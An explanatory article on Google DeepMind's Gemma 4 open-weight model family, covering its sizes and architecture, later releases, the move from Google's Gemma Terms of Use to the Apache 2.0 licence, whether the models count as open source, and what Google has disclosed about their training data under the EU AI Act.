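# Gemma 4: Google DeepMind's open-weight models and their Apache 2.0 licence

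## What did Google release in April 2026?

Gemma 4 is a family of open-weight AI models from Google DeepMind. Google released it on 2 April 2026 in four sizes: E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B and 31B. Anyone may download the models, run them on their own machines and alter them. All four accept text, images and video and produce text, and E2B and E4B also accept speech. The models come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, whereas Google wrote its own terms for earlier Gemma models. News reports on the day, such as 9to5Google's *Google announces open Gemma 4 model with Apache 2.0 license* (2026), put the licence in the headline.

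In its launch post, *Gemma 4*, Google said the two small models were meant for phones and the two large ones for personal computers and workstations. It also noted that the 31B model then ranked third among open models on the Arena text leaderboard, which rates models by people's blind choices between two answers. Google added a fifth size, 12B, for laptops in June.

The parameter counts, inputs and context windows below come from Google DeepMind's model card *Gemma 4 31B*, a reference sheet that accompanies the model. Google named the hardware in its launch posts. B stands for billion and K for thousand.

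| Model | Parameters | Inputs | Context window | Intended hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2.3B effective, 5.1B in total | Text, images, video, audio | 128K tokens | Phones and small boards such as the Raspberry Pi |
| E4B | 4.5B effective, 8B in total | Text, images, video, audio | 128K tokens | Phones and small boards such as the Raspberry Pi |
| 12B (added 3 June 2026) | 11.95B | Text, images, video, audio | 256K tokens | Laptops with 16 GB of memory |
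| 26B-A4B | 25.2B in total, 3.8B active per token | Text, images, video | 256K tokens | One 80 GB data-centre graphics card, or a consumer card with compressed weights |
| 31B | 30.7B | Text, images, video | 256K tokens | One 80 GB data-centre graphics card, or a consumer card with compressed weights |

### Parameters, tokens and context

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model or train it further on their own examples, which developers call fine-tuning. The names of the Gemma 4 models give parameter counts in billions, but not all in the same way. The 26B-A4B model has 25.2 billion parameters without its vision encoder, the component that converts an image into a form the language model can process. The name apparently includes the encoder, which has 550 million parameters according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical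 Report* (2026), bringing the total to about 25.8 billion.

The E in E2B and E4B stands for "effective". The effective parameter count leaves out per-layer embeddings, which are lookup tables that give each layer of the model its own vector for a token. In E2B these tables hold 2.34 billion parameters, slightly more than the 2.27 billion in the rest of the language model, so a developer who downloads the "2B" model receives about five billion parameters.

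Gemma 4 handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary of about 262,000. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Images also use tokens, and the developer chooses how many each image may take, from 70 to 1,120. Google DeepMind recommends the low settings for captions and video and the high ones for reading small print. The model processes video as still frames, at one frame per second for up to 60 seconds, so a full minute at the lowest setting uses 4,200 tokens. Audio clips may last up to 30 seconds.

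The context window is the largest number of tokens, prompt and answer together, that a model can take into account at once. A window of 128K tokens holds very roughly 100,000 English words, the length of a novel, but the models do not use all of that text equally well. In MRCR, a test reported in the model card, the model has to find a particular one of eight similar items in a long conversation. With 128K tokens, 31B scored 66.4%, while E2B, whose window is nominally just long enough for the task, scored 19.1%.

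### Dense models and a mixture of experts

E2B, E4B, 12B and 31B are dense models, so every token passes through all of the main parameters. The 26B-A4B model is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain 128 small sub-networks, called "experts". A routing step selects eight of them for each token, and a ninth, shared expert always runs. Each token therefore uses only about 3.8 billion parameters, which is why the name includes "A4B" (A for "active").

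The design reduces computation, and Google DeepMind says the model runs almost as fast as one with four billion parameters. It doesn't save memory, because the next token may need a different eight experts and so all 26 billion parameters have to stay loaded, as Google explains in its developer documentation. Google offers 26B-A4B to people who want quick responses, and 31B to those who want the best output or a base for fine-tuning.

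### Pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions

Each size comes in two versions, pre-trained and instruction-tuned. The pre-trained version has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of web pages, code and other material. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions. The instruction-tuned version has been trained further to respond to requests. People who chat with Gemma 4 are using this version, and Google DeepMind's published benchmark scores are also for this version.

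The difference between the pre-trained and instruction-tuned models affects fine-tuning. Pre-trained models end their output with a marker for the end of the text, while instruction-tuned models use a marker for the end of their turn in the conversation. The Gemma Team tells developers to put the matching marker in their training examples.

Instruction tuning also gave Gemma 4 a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers turn it on with a marker at the start of the system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation. The reasoning appears in a separate block from the answer, so an application can hide it from the user. Google DeepMind asks developers to delete the reasoning from earlier turns and keep only the final answers, except while the model is in the middle of using a tool. When thinking mode is off, 12B, 26B-A4B and 31B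 still produce an empty reasoning block, but E2B and E4B do not.

Function calling connects the model to other software. The developer describes the available functions in the system prompt. When a request needs one of them, the model writes the function's name and input values in a fixed format. The developer's program then reads this call, runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. In an example from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the developer has declared a function that searches for trains. A user requests a ticket, the model generates a question about the destination, the user answers "To Rome", and the model writes a call to the search function with Rome as the destination. In industry usage, an agent is software that chains many such calls to complete a task, and Google advertised Gemma 4 for this use in particular.

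### Open weights and the link to Gemini

Google's main commercial models, the Gemini series, are closed. Customers send text to Google's servers and receive an answer, but they never hold the weights. With an open-weight model, the user keeps a copy that can run without an internet connection and that Google cannot take back. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so that outsiders can study how it was made and try to reproduce it. Gemma 4 is open-weight but not fully open, because Google describes its training data only in broad categories, such as web documents, code and images. The term "open-weight" applies regardless of the licence, so Gemma 3 was open-weight too, although its terms prohibited certain uses.

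The Gemma series began in February 2024 with two text-only models, of two and seven billion parameters, and a context window of about 8,000 tokens. Gemma 2 followed in June 2024 with sizes up to 27 billion. Gemma 3, in March 2025, added image input and a window of 128K tokens on all but its smallest size. Later that year Google released Gemma 3n, a version for phones that introduced the per-layer embeddings now used in E2B and E4B. Google has always presented Gemma as related to Gemini, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes lightweight models "built from the same technology". It presents Gemma 4 as related to Gemini 3, whose Pro version was released as a proprietary model at the end of 2025, according to Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models*. The phrase "the same technology" is vague about how much the two lines share, but the Gemma Team names some common parts,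 including the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a technique that keeps training going when some of the chips fail. The Next Web (2026) reported that E2B and E4B are in turn the foundation of Gemini Nano 4, Google's model for Android phones.

### Releases since April

Google kept adding to the family after the launch. The main dates in 2026 are these:

- 5 May: Google announced multi-token prediction drafters, small companion models that speed up the main ones. The date is from *Gemma 4 Gets Multi-Token Prediction Drafters*, a post on a personal blog.
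- 3 June: the fifth size, 12B.
- 5 June: quantised checkpoints, which are copies of the models with fewer bits per weight, so that they need less memory. Lacombe and Sanseviero (2026), in *Gemma 4 QAT models*, announced them for phones and laptops.
- 2 July: the technical report.
- 20 August: Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, announced that downloads of all Gemma generations together had passed one billion.

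The drafters speed up text generation, which normally requires a full pass through a language model's weights for every token. Google's *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction* describes how a small drafter guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass. When the main model rejects a guess, it supplies the correct token, and the drafter starts again from there. Because the main model determines every final token, quality does not suffer, and generation runs up to about three times faster, according to InfoQ's *Gemma 4 Multi-Token Prediction Delivers up to ~3x Faster Token Generation* (2026). The drafters range from 76 million parameters for E2B to 500 million for 31B.

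Google trained 12B from scratch to process images and audio without separate encoders. The other Gemma 4 models pass images through an encoder before the language model receives them, and the small models do the same with audio. Google argued in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* that such encoders add delay and take up memory. In 12B, a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters replaces the 550-million-parameter vision encoder. For sound, the model cuts the recording into 40-millisecond slices and projects each one directly into the same numerical space as the text tokens. 12B is therefore the only one of the three larger models that accepts audio.

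Google DeepMind's official documentation site, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still presented Gemma 4 as the current generation on 23 November 2026. By early December, neither Gemma 5 nor a sixth size of Gemma 4 had appeared. Google has instead released models for particular purposes. By August, Google DeepMind was listing DiffusionGemma, a text generator that it built on Gemma 4 and designed for speed. On 6 October, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026) introduced a model that turns text and other media into lists of numbers, which software can compare for search. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) followed on 3 December with a model for developers of clinical tools.

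CellGemma, released on 1 December, is a specialised model that differs greatly from the original and does not chat. Razzaq (2026), in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*, describes how Google added about 20,000 human gene symbols to E4B's vocabulary, so that each gene is one token. The input is a list of the 1,000 most active genes in a cell, together with a treatment such as a drug. The model predicts which genes will become more or less active than they would under the treatment's average effect. CellGemma did better than a simple baseline, which predicts the average effect for every cell, on all 32 sets of held-out data that Google tested, though by widely varying margins. The correlation between predicted and measured changes rose from 0.26 to 0.56 on one dataset but only from 0.13 to 0.15 on another. The model card includes no comparison with other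 specialised models.

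## What changed when Gemma moved to Apache 2.0?

With Gemma 4, Google dropped its list of prohibited uses and its contractual right to cut off anyone who broke the rules. Companies that redistribute the models no longer have to impose Google's restrictions on their own customers. They could sell products built on Gemma even before the change, although some reports in April suggested otherwise.

### The old Gemma Terms of Use

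Google wrote the *Gemma Terms of Use* for the first Gemma models in February 2024 and has revised them several times. The version dated 1 April 2026, the day before Gemma 4 came out, applies to the earlier models. The terms are a contract that people accept by using, altering or sharing one of those models, wherever they got their copy.

Users may not use the models to break the law or to do anything banned by Google's separate *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*. Much of the policy, in the version of 21 February 2024, covers conduct that is illegal in most countries, such as fraud, malware and child abuse material. Other rules go further. For instance, users may not generate pornography, except in scientific, educational, documentary or artistic work, and they may not try to get round the model's safety filters.

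Some entries are hard to apply. One bans "making automated decisions" that affect people's rights or well-being in areas such as employment, housing and insurance. It appears under a heading about content intended to mislead, so a company that sorts job applications with Gemma could argue that the ban doesn't apply because it deceives nobody. A cautious lawyer might not rely on that argument. Another entry bans content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people", which arguably covers a bank's letter refusing a loan.

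Google reserved the right to update the policy "from time to time". The terms refer to the policy by its web address, so a business could not be sure that a use Google allowed would stay allowed. It is unclear whether a stricter policy would bind someone who had downloaded a model under a milder one.

The first version of the terms also required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, disliked this clause because people often run their own copy of a model so that an update can't break prompts they have tested. He later found the same requirement in the licences of other open models, including the image generator Stable Diffusion. Google has since dropped the clause.

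Anyone who passes on a Gemma model, altered or not, has four duties:

- They must put Google's use restrictions into their own contract with the recipient, as an enforceable term, and tell later users about them.
- They must give every recipient a copy of Google's terms.
- They must mark any files that they changed.
- They must include a text file with a one-sentence notice that the Gemma terms apply.

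Google set the same conditions in its March 2025 version, the month Gemma 3 came out. The notice is easy to provide. One fine-tuned model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, includes it as a 97-byte file. The contract term takes more work, because a supplier with a hundred customers has to write Google's rules into a hundred agreements, and any customer who passes the model on has to do the same. A supplier that keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model as an online service doesn't have to provide the notice file, but the contract term still applies because "distribution" includes online services.

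Google also reserved the right to restrict use, "remotely or otherwise", if it reasonably believes that someone is breaking the terms. It can't remotely restrict a copy on someone else's offline computer, so this power matters mainly for online services. Under the broader termination clause, Google may end the agreement if a user breaches any term, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and of any model derived from it. The terms don't provide for a warning or time to fix the breach.

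### Models trained on Gemma's outputs

Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, a method called distillation. Two definitions determine whether Google's terms covered a model trained on Gemma's outputs.

Google claims no rights in Gemma's outputs, and a user may publish or sell text that Gemma generated without attaching any terms to it. But the restrictions also cover "Model Derivatives", which include modified versions of Gemma, works based on Gemma, and any other model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, operations or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The definition expressly includes training on synthetic data that Gemma generated. Google already used this wording in April 2024.

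So the old terms covered some models trained on Gemma's outputs, even if they contained none of its weights. The test was whether the developer wanted the new model to perform like Gemma. A general chatbot trained on a million Gemma conversations would clearly meet it. A small filter that learned from Gemma's labels to recognise complaints among customer emails probably wouldn't, since it would copy only one narrow skill. The terms set no threshold between those cases.

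It is also doubtful whether the definition could bind someone who trains a model on text generated by Gemma and found on the web. That person may never have used Gemma, and a contract normally binds only those who have accepted it.

### What Apache 2.0 permits and requires

Apache 2.0 dates from January 2004 and was a standard software licence long before companies released language models. It has no list of prohibited uses. The full text is in SPDX's catalogue of common licences, under *Apache License 2.0* (2004).

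The copyright grant is worldwide, free of charge, perpetual and irrevocable. It allows anyone to copy, alter, display, distribute and sublicense the work. *Licence Profile*, a law-journal article on Apache 2.0, points out that this wording follows the exclusive rights in US copyright law. That makes the grant far less ambiguous, at least in the United States, than the brief permission in the older BSD licence.

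Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights. The old Gemma terms don't mention patents, and Google kept every right it didn't expressly grant. Under Apache 2.0, each contributor licenses any of its patents that its own contribution necessarily infringes. If Google held a patent on a method built into Gemma 4, it could not use that patent against someone for running the model. The grant doesn't cover patents that a user infringes only by adding something new.

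If a user sues anyone claiming that the licensed work infringes a patent, the user loses the patent licence for that work on the day of filing but keeps the copyright licence. This discourages a company from building on Gemma 4 while suing others for using it.

People who only use or alter the model privately have no duties under the licence. Those who distribute copies must include the licence text, mark the files they changed and keep existing copyright, patent and trademark notices. If the original came with a NOTICE file, they must reproduce its attributions too. They may license their changes on their own terms, including under a paid, closed licence.

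Apache 2.0 is much the same as the old Gemma terms on trademarks, warranties and liability. It gives no right to use Google's names and logos, except as is customary when describing where the work came from. It provides no warranty, not even that the work doesn't infringe anyone's rights, and contributors aren't liable for damage unless the law or a written agreement makes them so. A distributor may sell its own warranty but must bear the cost alone.

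Google can't withdraw the licence from people who comply with it. Apart from the patent clause, the licence has no termination provision, and it doesn't require anyone to delete anything. Someone who distributes copies without meeting the conditions has no permission to do so, and the copyright owner could sue. Google can release a later model under another licence, but people who already have Gemma 4 keep their rights to it.

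RedMonk's *AI* (2024), a post by a firm of software industry analysts, noted that it was unclear whether copyright applies to the numerical parts of a model, such as its weights. If it doesn't, people need no copyright licence to copy the weights, and the conditions of Apache 2.0 would be hard to enforce. Google's old terms were less exposed to this problem because they were written as a contract. The uncertainty is harmless for most users of Gemma 4 because the licence already permits nearly everything they might want to do.

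| | Gemma Terms of Use (earlier models) | Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed, within the use restrictions | Allowed |
| Prohibited uses | Illegal uses and those on Google's list, which Google may update | None in the licence |
| Duties when passing on a model | Impose Google's restrictions by contract; supply the terms; mark changes; add a notice | Supply the licence; mark changes; keep existing notices |
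| Online services | Count as distribution | No duties if nobody receives a copy |
| Outputs | Google claims no rights | Not mentioned |
| Models trained on outputs | Covered if meant to perform similarly to Gemma | Not mentioned |
| Patents | No express grant | Express grant, which ends if the user sues over the work |
| Termination by Google | For any breach, with a duty to delete all copies and derivatives | No such clause |
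| Google's trademarks | No right to use them | No right, except to describe the work's origin |
| Warranty | None | None |
| Governing law | California, with courts in Santa Clara County | Not specified |

### One firm under both licences

Suppose a firm fine-tunes the 31B model to answer questions about insurance policies, sells copies of the fine-tuned model to insurers, and then trains a smaller model on its answers. Google never offered 31B under the old terms, but those terms would apply to a firm that did the same with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

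Under the Gemma terms, a firm may fine-tune Gemma for insurers, and the resulting model is a Model Derivative. The firm may set its own price and owes Google no payment. Its sales contract must include Google's use restrictions, and each insurer must receive the Gemma terms and the required notice. If an insurer wants the model to approve or reject claims by itself, someone has to decide whether the restriction on automated decisions forbids it.

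The smaller model is probably also a Model Derivative, because the firm wants it to behave like the first. The drafting leaves a small gap, since the clause on training refers to the output "of Gemma" and these answers come from a modified Gemma. However, Google's general definition of output includes the output of derivatives. A careful firm would assume that the restrictions apply and attach them to the second product too. If it left the restrictions out of one contract, Google could terminate the agreement, and the firm would have to delete the original Gemma and both of its own models.

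Under Apache 2.0, the firm can fine-tune 31B without formalities. When it sells copies, it must include the licence text, mark the files it changed and keep any notices. It can set the other terms of the contract itself, and may forbid the insurers to share its model even though Google allows sharing of the original. If it keeps the model on its own servers and sells only the answers, it distributes no copies and appears to have no duties. It may tell customers that the product is based on Gemma 4, but it may not present it as a Google product.

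Apache 2.0 has no rule about outputs. It defines a derivative work as one based on or derived from the original, and a smaller model trained only on Gemma's answers contains none of Gemma's files. Even if a court treated that model as a derivative, the firm that trained it would only have to supply the licence and the notices, so the classification matters much less than it did under the old terms.

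DeepReinforce has done something close to the first part of this example. Its Ornith-1.0 coding models are built on Gemma 4 and on Qwen 3.5, a Chinese model, and it released them under the short, permissive MIT licence. As far as Willison (2026) could tell, the licences of the underlying models allow this. With an older Gemma as the base, DeepReinforce could not have used the MIT licence alone, because it would have had to add Google's use restrictions. With Gemma 4, it still has to pass on the Apache text and notices for the parts that came from Google.

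### Did Gemma 3 bar commercial use?

Some coverage of the launch suggested that companies could not use earlier Gemma models commercially. *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0 License*, an article on the blog of the marketing agency TechWyse, said that developers now had commercial deployment rights "they did not previously hold".

The Gemma terms contain no ban on commercial use, no fee, and no limit on a user's revenue or number of customers. They also cover people who accept them on behalf of a company. When Google released the first models, its *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) described them as freely available to "individual developers, researchers, and commercial users".

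The old terms did rule out certain businesses. A company could not sell a sexual chatbot built on Gemma 3, for example. Other companies had to pay for legal review and accept the risk that Google might change the policy. Later in the same article, TechWyse wrote more accurately that the switch removed "legal friction". The Register's *Google battles Chinese open-weights models with Gemma 4* also correctly reported that enterprises no longer had to fear that Google would end their access.

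The old terms didn't prevent wide use. By the launch of Gemma 4, developers had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and published more than 100,000 variants, by Google's count. Those figures don't show how many companies looked at the licence and chose another model.

### Google's reasons and the reactions

In 2024 Google defended Gemma's terms on grounds of safety. It praised open-source licences for letting people modify technology without restriction, but warned that this lack of restrictions "can raise risks" when the user is malicious. Google therefore required developers who used Gemma to agree to avoid harmful uses. It also argued that open-source concepts don't always fit AI systems, and was careful to call Gemma "open" but not "open source". RedMonk, whose customers include Google, praised it for making that distinction.

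Two years later, Google emphasised convenience and control. In its launch post, it wrote, "You gave us feedback, and we listened," and promised developers "digital sovereignty", meaning control over their own data, infrastructure and models. On its open-source blog, Google gave three reasons: autonomy to build on the models, control over where they run, and clarity about rights and responsibilities. Developers could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service" like those Google had previously imposed.

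Only part of this follows from the licence. Gemma 3 users could already run the model on their own machines and keep their data private. The gain in clarity is more convincing, because many companies know Apache 2.0 and don't need to study it again. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports that around 23% of models labelled "open" used Apache 2.0, more than any other licence, while nearly 60% had no licence at all. By contrast, the ScanCode database, which helps companies identify the licences in their software, lists Google's use policy as "Proprietary Free", a category that a compliance team may well want to check by hand.

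Google didn't explain in either launch post why the safety argument it made for a use policy in 2024 no longer applied. It also didn't mention competition as a motive, although several rivals already used Apache 2.0.

Developers welcomed the change. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, called it "a huge milestone", according to an Ars Technica report reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License*. He expected it to help developers use Gemma in more projects. Hugging Face hosts the models, so it has an interest in seeing more people build on them. Willison, who had called the Gemma licence "slightly janky" in 2025, was glad that Gemma 4 came without the additional terms that had "afflicted" its predecessors.

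Apache 2.0 removes only some of the difficulties that lawyers had seen with open models well before the switch. Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Models*, which the law firm Hunton republished, warned that open models are harder to adopt than ordinary open-source software because they have components besides software. A company can't tell from a familiar licence on the weights what rights other people may have in the training data, and Google gives no warranty about those rights.

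### What the switch did not change

The new licence doesn't apply to older models. Anyone who downloaded Gemma 3 remains bound by the Gemma terms, as does anyone they pass it on to. This could cause problems for a company that moves to Gemma 4 but keeps its old training data. If Gemma 3 generated that data, and the company uses it to make a new model perform like Gemma 3, the new model may count as a Model Derivative of Gemma 3, even though it started from Apache-licensed weights.

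Google's new models do not all have the same licence. DiffusionGemma, the fast text generator, is under Apache 2.0, but Google's medical models are under its *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*. Like the old Gemma terms, these restrict use and require distributors to pass on a notice.

Using Gemma 4 for fraud, defamation or breaches of privacy is still illegal, even though the licence no longer prohibits it. Illegal use of an earlier Gemma model also breaches the user's contract with Google, which can respond by terminating the agreement. With Gemma 4, enforcement is left to the authorities and the people harmed.

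Online services that run Gemma 4 set their own conditions. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer called Dawid_M asked what he could build with Gemma 4 through AI Studio, Google's service for developers. The reply explained that Google's API terms and use policy applied because he was not running downloaded weights. He could connect the model to his own tools, but not resell free access or run a public commercial application on the free tier. Google may also use free-tier prompts and answers to improve its products. The *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, Google's general policy for such services, bans many of the same things as the old Gemma policy.

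Google can also withdraw a hosted model. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* reported that Google removed Gemma from AI Studio in 2025 after the model falsely linked Senator Marsha Blackburn to criminal activity. Developers who relied on AI Studio had to find another host, but downloaded copies still worked.

Other hosts add more terms. On the trial page for one Gemma model, NVIDIA applies its own trial terms and model licence, then lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma Terms of Use and the Gemma Prohibited Use Policy as additional information. A customer can't easily tell from that list whether Google's old restrictions are supposed to apply.

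### The missing licence file

Software projects under Apache 2.0 usually include the licence text in a file called LICENSE. After the launch, Hugging Face user namton1727 noticed that the download page for the instruction-tuned E4B named the licence but had no such file. The user asked Google to add one, in *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, so that people who redistribute the model could be sure of their legal position.

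The request still had no reply in early August 2026. The pre-trained version, Google's *gemma-4-E4B*, had no LICENSE file in July either, although Google had just updated its page to add the technical report. A user's copy of the instruction-tuned model, Hugging Face's *Duplicate from google/gemma-4-E4B-it*, has neither a LICENSE nor a NOTICE file.

Omitting the licence text probably has little legal effect, since Google DeepMind names Apache 2.0 as the licence in the model card. But anyone who distributes a copy must supply the licence text, so a company that forwards Google's files has to add the standard text itself.

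## Is Gemma 4 open source, and what is known about its training?

Gemma 4 has an open-source licence, but it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The initiative, a non-profit that approves open-source licences, also expects AI developers to publish their training code and a detailed account of their data. Google has published neither for Gemma 4. EU law has a looser definition, which Gemma 4 probably meets.

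### The dispute over the term

In its launch post, Google described Apache 2.0 under the heading "An open-source license", and on its open-source blog it correctly said that the Open Source Initiative had approved the licence. Neither post calls the models themselves open source, and Google DeepMind's model card calls them "open-weights models". Some reporters went further. *Google launches truly open source Gemma 4*, an article on the trade site Techstrong, said that the licence had moved Gemma from "open weights" to "open source".

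For ordinary software that would be a fair description. A programmer who has the source code and an open licence can read the program, change it and rebuild it. A model's weights, by contrast, give little indication of how the developer arrived at them. The Open Source Initiative therefore requires three things from anyone who calls a model open source:

- **Data information:** a description of all the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list all public datasets, and any that outsiders can buy, with directions for obtaining them.
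- **Code:** the complete source code for processing the data, training the model and running it.
- **Parameters:** the weights, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them for any purpose.

The requirements are the same whether a developer calls the release a system, a model or a set of weights, so Google couldn't meet them by calling only the weights open source.

| Requirement | What Google has released for Gemma 4 | Met? |
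|---|---|---|
| Terms that allow any use, modification and sharing | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Parameters | Pre-trained and instruction-tuned weights | Yes |
| Code to run the models | Support in open-source libraries such as Transformers and vLLM | Yes |
| Code for data processing and training | General tools, but not the code and settings Google used | No |
| Full description of the training data | Broad categories | No |
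| List of public and purchasable datasets | None | No |

The general tools include MaxText, an open-source library that Google Cloud recommends for training experiments with 31B and 26B-A4B. Developers can use it to train the models further, but they can't repeat Google's own training run without the data and settings. The European Open Source AI Index, a database run with Dutch research funding, found similar gaps in Gemma 3, with no training code or details of the data available. It also judged that Gemma 3's licence was not open, and Google replaced that licence with Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4.

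The Open Source Initiative hasn't ruled on Gemma 4 and doesn't plan to review individual AI systems, according to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Its volunteers did test its definition of open source AI on several older models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Mixtral failed, even though the French company Mistral had released its weights under Apache 2.0. The licence can't have been the problem, so Mixtral must have lacked some of the other components the definition requires. Gemma 4 is in a similar position, with weights under Apache 2.0 but some of the other components missing.

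### How much the missing parts matter

Some critics want more than the definition requires. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a thread on the initiative's forum, one participant argued that openness depends more on data and code than on the licence of "a single derivative component", and accused Mistral of benefiting from "open-washing".

The Open Source Initiative doesn't require developers to release all their data, because that would exclude fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing. Developers must share any data they are free to share, and say where to get data that is public or for sale. They may withhold the rest if they describe it in enough detail that a hospital, for instance, could assemble an equivalent dataset from its own patients' records. Google could therefore withhold private user data and still meet the initiative's definition of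 open source AI.

The best argument that weights are enough is that developers mostly start from them when they modify a model. They built the many variants of earlier Gemma models without Google's training code. The initiative itself accepts that researchers don't necessarily use the original training data when they modify a trained model. An insurance software firm that wants to fine-tune the 31B model would gain little from code for a training run it couldn't afford to repeat.

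The licence permits people to study and retrain the model, but the materials they would need are not available. The Gemma Team says it removed benchmark questions from the training data, but outsiders can't check how well this worked. A newspaper can't find out whether its articles were in the data, and outsiders can't remove a disputed source and retrain the model.

### What Google has disclosed about training

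The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* and the model card outline Gemma 4's pre-training. The data has a cutoff of January 2025 and includes web documents, code, mathematical text and images, with content in over 140 languages. E2B, E4B and 12B also trained on audio. The Gemma Team filtered out benchmark questions, certain personal information and unsafe material, and tried to reduce the risk of recitation, in which a model repeats its training text. It kept the image and audio encoders fixed during pre-training in the models that have them.

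Google trained 31B on 10,240 TPU v6e chips, processors it designs for AI. It arranged them in 40 groups of 256 so that the groups could work on different data in parallel. It trained E4B and 26B-A4B on 6,144 v6e chips each, E2B on 4,096, and 12B on 12,288 chips of an older type, TPU v4.

These chip counts give little idea of how much each model was trained, because Google hasn't said how long the chips ran. The 31B model has about 13 times the effective parameters of E2B but used only two and a half times as many chips of the same type. It may have trained for much longer, or on fewer tokens, or both.

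The Gemma Team used an approach to instruction tuning (post-training) similar to the one for Gemma 3 and added the thinking mode. It removed duplicates, toxic answers and examples in which a model misstated its own identity. It also included examples that encourage the model to cite the text it is given, express uncertainty or decline to answer. The team found that these examples made the models more accurate on factual tests without making them worse at other tasks, but it published no figures for this.

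Four important details are missing:

- **Token counts.** Kili Technology, a company that sells data-labelling services, pointed out that Google has given no figure for any of the five sizes.
- **Datasets.** Google hasn't named them or said what share of the mix each kind of data made up.
- **Training time.** Google has published neither the number of days nor the total chip-hours.
- **Reward design.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and training makes well-graded behaviour more likely. Google says that it used reinforcement learning, but not which tasks it set or how it graded them.

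The last omission makes the thinking mode hard to study. The Gemma Team presents this mode as the significant difference from Gemma 3 in post-training, but the technical report explains how to switch it on, not how the models learned to reason. NVIDIA's page for the model, *Gemma 4 31B IT* (2026), also lists the labelling method for the training data as "Undisclosed".

### Google's summary for the EU

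The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers all five sizes of Gemma 4, and its first version is dated 31 July 2026. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) requires providers to complete the form before they place a model on the EU market, and Google placed Gemma 4 there in April. Enforcement began on 2 August.

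The summary contains information on sources that Google left out of the technical report:

- **Synthetic data.** Google relied on its Gemini 3 models to generate training data. It "may" also have used fine-tuned internal models.
- **Crawled data.** Google's crawlers collected public web pages from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors", among others.
- **Private datasets.** Google describes datasets from third parties that cover educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics. It names none of them.
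- **Licensed data.** The template has tick boxes for commercial licensing deals and the media they cover, but no field for names. Readers can't learn from it which rightsholders a provider has paid.
- **User data.** Google writes that it uses data from its products, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps", to train AI models, with consent where the law requires it.
- **Other data.** This includes material that Google acquires or generates in its business, or gets directly from its workforce.

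The entry on synthetic data gives a concrete link between Gemma 4 and Gemini 3, whereas Google says in its marketing only that they share technology. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) notes that Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, so text from that model can hardly fall within the January 2025 cutoff. The cutoff probably applies to the pre-training data, with Gemini's outputs added in post-training. The template has a field for the latest date of data collection, but Google entered the model's knowledge cutoff instead.

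The statement about user data refers to Google's AI models in general, so it doesn't establish how many Gemini conversations, if any, went into Gemma 4. Web publishers face similar uncertainty. Google says its crawlers obey robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should avoid, and that publishers can use a control called Google-Extended to manage the use of their content in training. But it describes that control as applying to the Gemini models behind certain products and doesn't mention Gemma.

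The summary also cannot show the missing token count, because its template has only three size bands for text: under one billion tokens, one billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries. In August, AIAL gave Google's summary for Gemma 4 a C for both transparency (59.5%) and usefulness (53.6%). The section on public datasets scored zero for usefulness because Google put a general description in the template's field for listing large datasets. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such details should help rightsholders assess whether a provider respected the conditions for using their work.

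AIAL also found that the document differed only slightly from the one for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had dated 2 July. The two models may share most of their sources, or Google may have written answers vague enough to fit both. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL criticised Google for covering whole model families in single documents, which makes it hard to tell what data went into a particular model. It also noted that no provider had listed the websites it crawled.

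AIAL later raised Gemma 4's transparency grade to C+ in its table of grades, *GPAI Training Transparency*. Gemma 4 was level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on transparency and ahead of it on usefulness. Small developers that favour openness did much better. The French company Pleias, for example, received A+ on both measures for two of its models. The grades reflect AIAL's own scoring method and are not findings that a company broke the law. AIAL also listed DiffusionGemma, the text generator built on Gemma 4, among the models that needed a summary but for which it could not find one.

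### What the EU AI Act requires of open models

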